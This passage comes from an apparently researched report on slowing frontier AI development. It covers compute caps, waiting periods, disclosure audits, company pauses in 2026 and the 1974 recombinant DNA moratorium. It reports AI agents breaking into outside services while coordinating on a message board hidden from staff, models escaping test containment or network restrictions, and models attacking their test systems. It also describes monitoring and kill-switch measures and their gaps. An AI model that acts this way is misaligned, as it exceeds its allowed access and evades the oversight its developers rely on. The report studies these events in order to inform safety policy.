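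The six-week delay gains so little because it postpones only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Researchers can keep testing algorithms and preparing data. If software progress makes compute 3.5 times as effective each year, the delayed run will start with software about 16% better than it would otherwise have had. If the yearly factor is ten, the improvement is about 30%.

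Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such unused improvements a "software overhang". They could cause a sudden jump later, and China or other rivals could obtain them before training resumes. Delaying only training therefore carries some of the dangers of a pause without gaining much time.

Lifland thinks the figure of two or three days is slightly too low. One possible reason is that the standard version of the model applies each new algorithm to all the compute a company has ever spent on training, as if today's discovery could improve an AI model that finished training last year. A company actually has to do more training to benefit from a new algorithm, so delaying training matters somewhat more than it does in the model.

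Waiting periods gain more because they slow the work on every generation of models. Suppose each new model makes research *k* times as fast, and researchers must wait for a time *w* before using it. They work at the old speed during the wait, so the next model arrives later by

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If *k* is 2, a 14-day wait delays each generation by seven days, or four weeks in total after four generations. If *k* is only 1.1, it delays each generation by little more than a day. A waiting period therefore causes the longest delays when AI is speeding up research dangerously fast. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt such an acceleration will happen will accept a waiting period, since they should expect it to have little effect.

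The estimate for the 60–90 day period assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. If a company could keep updating a model without starting a new waiting period, it would lose much less time. The rule would also have to cover other companies' models, or a company could do its research with a rival's model while waiting to use its own.

Caps and waiting periods slow progress at different stages. A constant cap slows progress immediately, but most of the time it gains comes at fairly low levels of capability. A waiting period allows faster progress early and slower progress later, when researchers have better models to study. A waiting period also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or secretly align its successor with itself. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026)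 judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. Because the two are so close, they think advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

### Moving compute to customers and safety research

Larsen and Dean propose that companies keep their chips running but use fewer of them to improve capabilities. They give an example of how a company might divide its compute before and after the change.

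| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The example uses a 20% cap, which is looser than the 15% cap used to estimate a year's delay. The cap combines a slowdown and safety research in one policy, because companies can use the chips they take away from capabilities to run safety experiments or earn money from customers.

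The extra compute would probably help safety research less than the extra time. If safety's share of compute rose from 4% to 11%, with the diminishing returns that Gan assumed, safety research would go only about a third faster. A cap on capabilities research wouldn't guarantee even that speedup, because a company could use all the freed chips to serve paying customers. A government that wanted more safety research would also need to require a minimum share of compute for it.

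Verifying the shift would take four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip, and uses both AI and human reviewers to identify the jobs that contribute to capabilities.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
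4. An independent auditor checks them.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) add that each disclosure should describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would pick them at random, weighted by the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute outside that category were going to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work.

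Auditors could not detect every violation from a company's own logs. The company could pay another firm to run experiments or generate training data and then take the results back. Some customers also have contracts that forbid the company to keep their conversations, so auditors can't read them to check whether an apparent customer is doing AI research for the company. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%, two fifths more than the rule allows.

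One proposal would put the disclosures into a company's financial reports as soon as possible, so that executives could face penalties for false figures and would have a reason to check the numbers themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute and says it plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures.

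Classification may be the hardest step, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Their rule would have included the early research on training from human feedback. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They point out that a regulator could avoid classifying experiments by counting everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use their remaining compute for safety research.

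If the definition of capabilities research is too broad, safety projects with useful side effects would have to compete with capabilities projects for the same 15% of compute, and would often lose. A company would have more chips for safety research with no other benefits, but perhaps fewer for safety research that its customers would also value. Regulators could reduce this harm by letting auditors exempt particular projects, but the auditors would then have to make the judgments that a broad definition was meant to avoid.

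### Whether limits on compute also limit ideas

The one-year delay from a 15% cap depends on how much companies need compute to improve their software. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is what companies need most. Their model predicts AI's time horizon, METR's measure of how long a person would take to do the longest software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute for research and training also grew at a steady exponential rate.

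In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, with new ideas becoming harder to find. After a short adjustment, this gives

growth in time horizon = *a* × (1 + *b*) × growth in research compute

where *a* is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and *b* is the percentage rise in software efficiency from 1% more compute for experiments. Since both are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed human researchers to contribute as well, the reduction was still about 45%.

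One simulation used OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In that simulation, AI that can complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Later milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

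Tests on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were broadly consistent with the theory, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive. If the levelling off is real, a compute slowdown would cause even longer delays. For example, it would delay AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

The model also offers a rough check on the estimate for a 15% cap, although Whitfill and colleagues did not use it for this. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute reduces the compute for that research by a factor of 4.4. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so growth in the company's total compute would make up for the cut in 11–13 months. Progress would run about that far behind, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The agreement is mildly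 reassuring because only their model lets AI labour speed up research. But a percentage cap lets research compute keep growing, so the delay in this model never gets much longer than a year. A fixed limit on the number of chips would gain much more time.

The two approaches would give different answers if AI researchers could improve software quickly without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule this out. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) examines METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. One formula that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

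labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this formula, a cut from 66% to 15% makes software progress about half as fast, before counting the effect on training. If the exponent on compute were 0.2 instead, software progress would be about three quarters as fast as before. The cap's effect therefore depends heavily on this exponent, which researchers have not measured well.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests that researchers could still develop many ideas under a very strict limit on compute. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identified 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The original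 experiments on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, ran on a single machine with eight older chips.

This doesn't show that progress would have been half as fast, because Barnett counts each innovation equally, regardless of its value. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of testing whether ideas hold up in larger models. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably have learned to use them more efficiently. Barnett found that the hardware used to develop a typical innovation was roughly doubling each year, and projected a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

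Under a 15% cap, large AI companies would still have far more chips than that. They could pursue almost any single idea, but would test fewer at a time and take longer to learn which ones work in large models. Whitfill and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a cap on large companies, and Barnett's to a long international halt, during which small groups could keep making dangerous AI cheaper to build. Barnett concludes that governments would need other measures, such as laws, as well as compute limits to control algorithmic progress.

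### Limits that depend on evidence

Caps and waiting periods apply regardless of how dangerous current models are. The alternative is to act only when evidence of danger appears. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a version of this in August 2026. Under its plan, the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute towards safety research, society's defences against AI, or wider use of existing models.

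IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write the guidelines, but does not argue that the automation of AI research already justifies using them. The plan is attractive because people can agree on how to respond to a sudden acceleration even if they disagree about whether one will happen. If none happens, companies lose very little. Even a "paced" industry might improve its models much faster than it does today.

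The plan gains no time until somebody decides that a company has crossed a threshold. In August, IFP noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests suggested one. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's research was accelerating. It is unclear whether that finding should trigger a response, because IFP left the thresholds for the government to set.

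A stricter conditional rule would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough to use. If auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to stop until it addressed their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects they would often approve dangerous models, giving companies an official endorsement for continuing much as before.

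Westover thinks even perfect assessments of each model would not be enough. Thieves could steal algorithms from a company whose own models are safe and use them to build dangerous ones. A company that waits until a model is nearly too dangerous may also be unable to stop in time. Foreign governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, so a company can better show them it is serious by accepting a burdensome limit now.

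Westover would therefore restrict inputs immediately, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or by limiting research compute to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop better methods of assessing risk.

The best reply is that input limits can slow the wrong work. The AI Futures Project made this case in August, before it published Westover's critique. Suppose a company catches a model trying to align its successor with itself. A compute cap would let the company keep using the model at a smaller scale, but a safety-case rule would make it withdraw the model and fix the problem. A safety-case rule would also reward a company for choosing an algorithm ten times less efficient but much safer. If auditors are competent, the rule would also gain time late in development,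 when extra time is likely to be most valuable.

That reply describes a well-run system convincingly, and the AI Futures Project itself regards such a system as the ideal. It's weaker as a plan for early 2027, because competent auditors and accepted methods do not yet exist, and auditors could favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. Officials can check a compute limit more objectively, but they would still need to assess risk to choose its level. One way to combine the two would be to limit inputs regardless of the evidence and tighten the limit if a safety case fails, but never loosen it because one succeeds. Bad audits could then do less harm, though companies would lose some of the reward for making their systems safer.

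### How much risk a month removes

None of these simulations estimates how much safer AI becomes with each month gained. Gan's figure of 8.3% less danger for each month of research is based on risks that the AI Futures Project assumed. At that rate, a year's delay would remove about 65% of the danger, the four weeks gained from a 14-day waiting period would remove 8%, and the two or three days gained from postponing one training run would remove less than 1%. If research is a tenth as productive, the same year's delay would remove only about 10%.

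The starting risk matters just as much. In Gan's model, shifting compute early from customers to safety research cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, a drop of 24 percentage points. If the chance starts at 25%, the same shift cuts it to 14%, a drop of 11 points. Neither starting figure comes from observation.

Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate a more durable slowdown. Their model can't test that judgment because it doesn't include alignment research or diplomacy. It also assumes that companies obey the limits, though a trial of the disclosure system could show how easily companies evade those limits.

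## What companies did when they promised parallel safety work or paused

AI companies have tried both approaches. OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute for safety research while it continued building stronger models, and Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Neither promise lasted in its original form, yet in 2026 both companies paused or delayed some of their training. The evidence from these episodes is observational because the companies chose when to act. Most of what outsiders know about the results also comes from the companies themselves.

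### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. It made the promise because it thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and that people would be unable to supervise it with existing methods, which depend on humans judging a model's work.

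OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, until its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised 20% of compute.

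The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If the company's total quadrupled every year, the promised amount would equal 5% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after two. In Gan's models, 5% is the share a company gives to safety research anyway.

The team still produced useful work. Its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), trained GPT-4 on the error-filled answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 then did roughly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, better than the model it had learned from. Anthropic's agents worked on the same problem in 2026. OpenAI also provided most of a $10 million fund for outside researchers.

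The case is evidence that a company can quietly break a promise if the promise has no yearly schedule and nobody outside can check the accounts. It is weaker evidence that safety research always loses when it has to share chips with products. In November 2023, Sutskever, the team's leader, had voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, who was back as chief executive within days. After that, the team might have lost its chips under any policy.

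### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. It listed the safeguards each level required but did not promise any particular amount of research. If Anthropic became able to build models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, it would pause training or hold back the model. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

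The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise but gave the company more flexibility. Anthropic could use stopgap measures while it prepared the proper safeguards, and would stop training more capable models if those measures were inadequate. It could also lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without comparable protection, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk.

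The third version, in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to stop alone. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Time, Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

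Anthropic had announced no pauses under the earlier versions of its policy. Outsiders could not tell whether this was because the policy worked or because the company wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and could revise the policy. Claude Opus 4 is one case where the policy may have worked. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and it released the model with stricter safeguards that it had prepared in advance.

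OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a similar exception since 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Such clauses make sense for a company that believes stopping alone is useless. But they also mean that one careless company could lead all the others to loosen their rules, which is roughly what the policies were supposed to prevent.

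### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first paused after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had also got into four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). They had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that no one at OpenAI knew about. Hugging Face's chief executive called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

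OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

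A second reason for caution emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the break-in, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Forlini reports that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. The episode is one of the few in which an actual pause coincided with a written threshold, although the break-in had already forced OpenAI to stop some work.

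OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

In the meantime, OpenAI worked mostly on security engineering. It isolated its research systems more strictly from one another and from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and began testing the new barriers with simulated attacks. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes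 of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays" without giving a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size. Monitoring may cost more in the long run, because OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, monitored work that used to take ten months would take a year. OpenAI would lose two months every year, about four times the length of the pause. It can make up for this by buying more chips, but it could have used those chips for something else.

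Some safety research at OpenAI also stopped for at least part of August. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, and that a significant number of Astra jobs would stay paused until they had moved. When the danger is that a model will escape, researchers may have to stop running it, which also prevents them from studying it. This conflicts with the usual assumption in arguments for slowing down, that safety researchers can keep working with the latest models while everyone else waits.

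OpenAI later tested models on very difficult tasks it had built, which tempted them to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed the earliest stages of Astra's training, so two weeks' work cannot explain much of the difference. If anything, this favours the parallel approach, because the research continued while capabilities advanced. The comparison also covers only the kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

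### Anthropic's pause in the summer

Anthropic also paused in the summer but disclosed this only afterwards. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. About two weeks later, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July.

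In both incidents, Claude models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. Testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. In one case, an outside firm had set up its test environment wrongly, which gave the model unintended internet access. In the other, Britain's AI Security Institute had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 access, but the model did more than it was allowed to do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards by September.

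*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in Beijing Business Today (北京商报), reports that Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had got out of its test environment. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and froze the setup of some training environments.

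Moving engineers off products was a real sacrifice, which Anthropic could have avoided by fixing only the faulty test environment. The timing of the disclosure is less reassuring. Anthropic's remarks on 19 August may have been literally true, since the incidents happened without the usual guardrails, but a reader would be unlikely to have guessed that the company had itself paused training that summer. Other companies may have paused without saying so, or may have had good reason to pause but carried on.

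### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's new safeguards had a real test on 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, when an agent being trained to search for information got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for Chinese state television (吴, 2026).

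That is a vast improvement on agents that had cooperated for months without anyone noticing. But staff did not end the training run until two and a half hours later, although the August procedure gave them only half an hour to dismiss a serious alert or pause the activity. The kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The work done in August had made the monitoring much better, but containment still had a gap.

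On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, and any other use of them that involved tools. This was broader than the two-week pause in August, which had covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running. OpenAI blocked the gap in two separate layers of its defences. It said it would start a new run with more alignment measures rather than restart the one in which the agent had escaped, because the model had tried to get out even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

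Accounts of why OpenAI paused training differed. The Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), published in The Korea Herald, emphasised incidents from the summer in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before it announced the pause. They did not appear to have exposed any private information. OpenAI's incident report, however, linked the pause to the escape on 20 September, which OpenAI considered less severe than the July break-in.

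OpenAI gave no date for restarting. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The condition is sensible, but OpenAI alone would decide when it was met. By then, both companies' chief executives were calling for a wider slowdown, but President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

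### Anthropic's delay, waiting period and evaluators

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. Amodei stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That sets the delay apart from every earlier pause in 2026. Safety researchers could also keep using existing models, which OpenAI's researchers could not always do during their company's pauses. Judging by the AI Futures Project's simulations, however, the delay probably gains only a few days.

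Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a first small step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. The policy's effect depends heavily on which updates Anthropic counts as advancing the frontier.

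The third measure began earlier, in September, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to that of its own employees. The evaluators are supposed to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

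Outside evaluators could make the other promises more credible by checking whether companies kept them. At OpenAI in 2023, they could have reported how many chips the Superalignment team received. They could also check whether a waiting period applied to every important model, or whether a company had paused without telling anyone. This would work only if they were free to publish what they found.

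### Repairs and research time

People who favour slowing AI usually want time for research to catch up. Most of the time companies took in 2026 went on repairs.

| Action | Length | Fault to repair | Broader question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Weak isolation and gaps in monitoring | – |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Until 28 August | The same | Do smaller runs give enough evidence of alignment? |
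| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests | – |
| OpenAI's second pause | No end date when announced | A gap in network restrictions | How can training stop a model from trying to escape? |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Until at least January 2027 | None, according to Amodei | Are safety and security ready for the next model? |

A repair has a definite end because engineers know roughly what went wrong and can check whether they have fixed it. After the July break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards it already used in its products and found that they would have prevented it, but it had not applied them to its own research. Two weeks can be plenty of time to fix a gap like that, and more alignment research would not have sped up the work.

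Research time is harder to plan because nobody can predict how long it will take to learn why a model tries to escape, or whether a method that stops it will work on the next model. OpenAI's hold on its largest run comes closest to a pause for research, because the company used smaller runs to look for evidence of alignment before going further. The hold lasted only ten days beyond the announcement on 18 August, and OpenAI did not say what result would have extended it.

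The escape in September shows why the line between the two can blur. OpenAI could have stopped after closing the gap, which was a repair. It chose to abandon the run and train again because the model had looked for a way out. If models keep looking, security staff have to find every gap before the models do, and that gets harder as the models improve. A company can then make one successful repair after another without getting any closer to solving the underlying problem.

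### Criticism of voluntary pacing

Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere about the dangers. But he argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of those concerns whenever the two conflict. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

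Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators paid as much as Anthropic's staff would have to get the money from people invested in the company's success, while those paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the result would probably resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who approved its books until Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

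Two weeks before OpenAI's second pause, Altman was talking to staff about coordinating a pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra was so heavy at the time that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 Pro plan. A company that is short of chips loses less than usual by pausing research, since it may be able to use the freed chips to serve paying customers. The shortage does not prove a commercial motive, and the escape on 20 September was a good enough reason to stop. But it suggests that companies will find pausing easiest when chips are scarce, which may not be when the danger is greatest.

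Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that slowing down hurts them competitively. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop altogether if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

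Amodei also argues that good conduct spreads. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

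Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks this admission undermines the strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy both its safety practices and its pace, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some recruits praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

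Amodei's November essay answers part of the case Karpf made in September, because it asks for legislation rather than industry self-regulation. The legislation would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. The essay also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. If the law required evaluators, Anthropic could not send them away, and a government could pay them.

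The charge of self-interest is harder to answer, because a law that requires what Anthropic already does would burden its rivals more than it burdens Anthropic. The waiting period is a partial exception, because it would most hold back the company whose models speed up its research most, and in 2026 that was plausibly Anthropic. But 14 days is a modest sacrifice. A rule that delayed the leader by months, such as the longer waiting periods that the AI Futures Project has modelled, would better test how much Anthropic is willing to give up.

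### Evidence from short, voluntary pauses

These episodes show that a leading company can stop part of its training for weeks while its rivals continue, keep its products running, and then resume. Investors did not abandon OpenAI after its two-week pause or Anthropic after its pause of several weeks, and both went back to training stronger models. The pauses in the summer of 2026 don't support the fear that any pause would lead to a permanent halt. They leave the argument against a two-year pause largely intact, because people who fear one never predicted disaster from a pause of a few weeks.

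The effect on safety is much harder to judge. The best evidence is that between July and September, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring and went from missing months of misbehaviour to catching an escape in 15 minutes. But this compares two incidents, involving different agents, as described by the company responsible for both. OpenAI would also have had to improve its monitoring after July without the pause. The pause probably let it do so sooner and with less risk of another break-in, but we can't tell by how much without a comparable case in which training continued.

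Companies paused when an incident had embarrassed them or when they judged the delay acceptable, so their experience is weak evidence of how a pause would go at a moment of intense competition. The cases also don't show how rivals respond. Anthropic paused because of its own incidents in July, so its pause is not evidence that it was following OpenAI's example. No company has publicly tried the kind of pause that Irving describes, which ends if others do not join.

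Anthropic's current delay could be more informative than the earlier pauses, because no fault forced the company to stop. But someone would have to record what its researchers do with the time and what they learn between November and January. The embedded evaluators are well placed to do this. Even a report that pretraining began on schedule with the main safety questions still open would be useful evidence, provided that Anthropic let them publish it.

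## Pauses in biological research and the safety work done during them

Biologists have twice paused dangerous experiments and later resumed them, both times long enough ago that we can see how the time was used. In 1974, molecular biologists deferred some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make three kinds of virus more dangerous. Much safety research followed the 1974 pause, but nearly all of it was done after most of the experiments had resumed. The 2014 pause produced a very long risk assessment and a new policy that officials hardly used.

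### The recombinant DNA halt

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. By 1973, they could put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a harmful piece of DNA might spread.

In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) covered experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and ones that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Researchers could go on putting other animal DNA into bacteria, though Berg's committee asked them not to do so lightly. The committee admitted it was acting on potential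 rather than demonstrated risk. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The pause on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat or drink at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks, showered before leaving and treated all waste and exhaust air.

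The meeting did not simply lift the restrictions. It relaxed some, kept others and added a few.

| Experiment | Berg's committee, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal virus DNA in bacteria | Deferred | Moderate-risk laboratory, usually with weakened bacteria |
| Random DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory with weakened bacteria |
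| New antibiotic resistance | Deferred | Moderate- or high-risk laboratory for bacteria that infect people |
| Toxin genes | Deferred | Still deferred |
| DNA from highly dangerous germs | No separate rule | Deferred |

The most important safety idea at Asilomar was to use weakened bacteria that could not multiply outside the laboratory. The scientists thought these bacteria could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Nobody had finished making any, but the scientists expected to have some soon. Until then, anyone who wanted to put random mammalian DNA into bacteria had to wait, even though the official halt was over and had never covered that work.

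The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For one class of weakened bacteria, they required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to preserve the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, led the team that made the first *E. coli* strain to meet this limit. Its cells burst as they grew if they lacked a chemical that is scarce in the human gut, and bile also killed them. The strain took well over a year to make, much longer than the halt lasted.

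### What researchers learned afterwards

When scientists met at Asilomar, they still knew very little about the hazards. Berg and colleagues wrote that there was little information on how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and none on whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. They gave research on these questions high priority.

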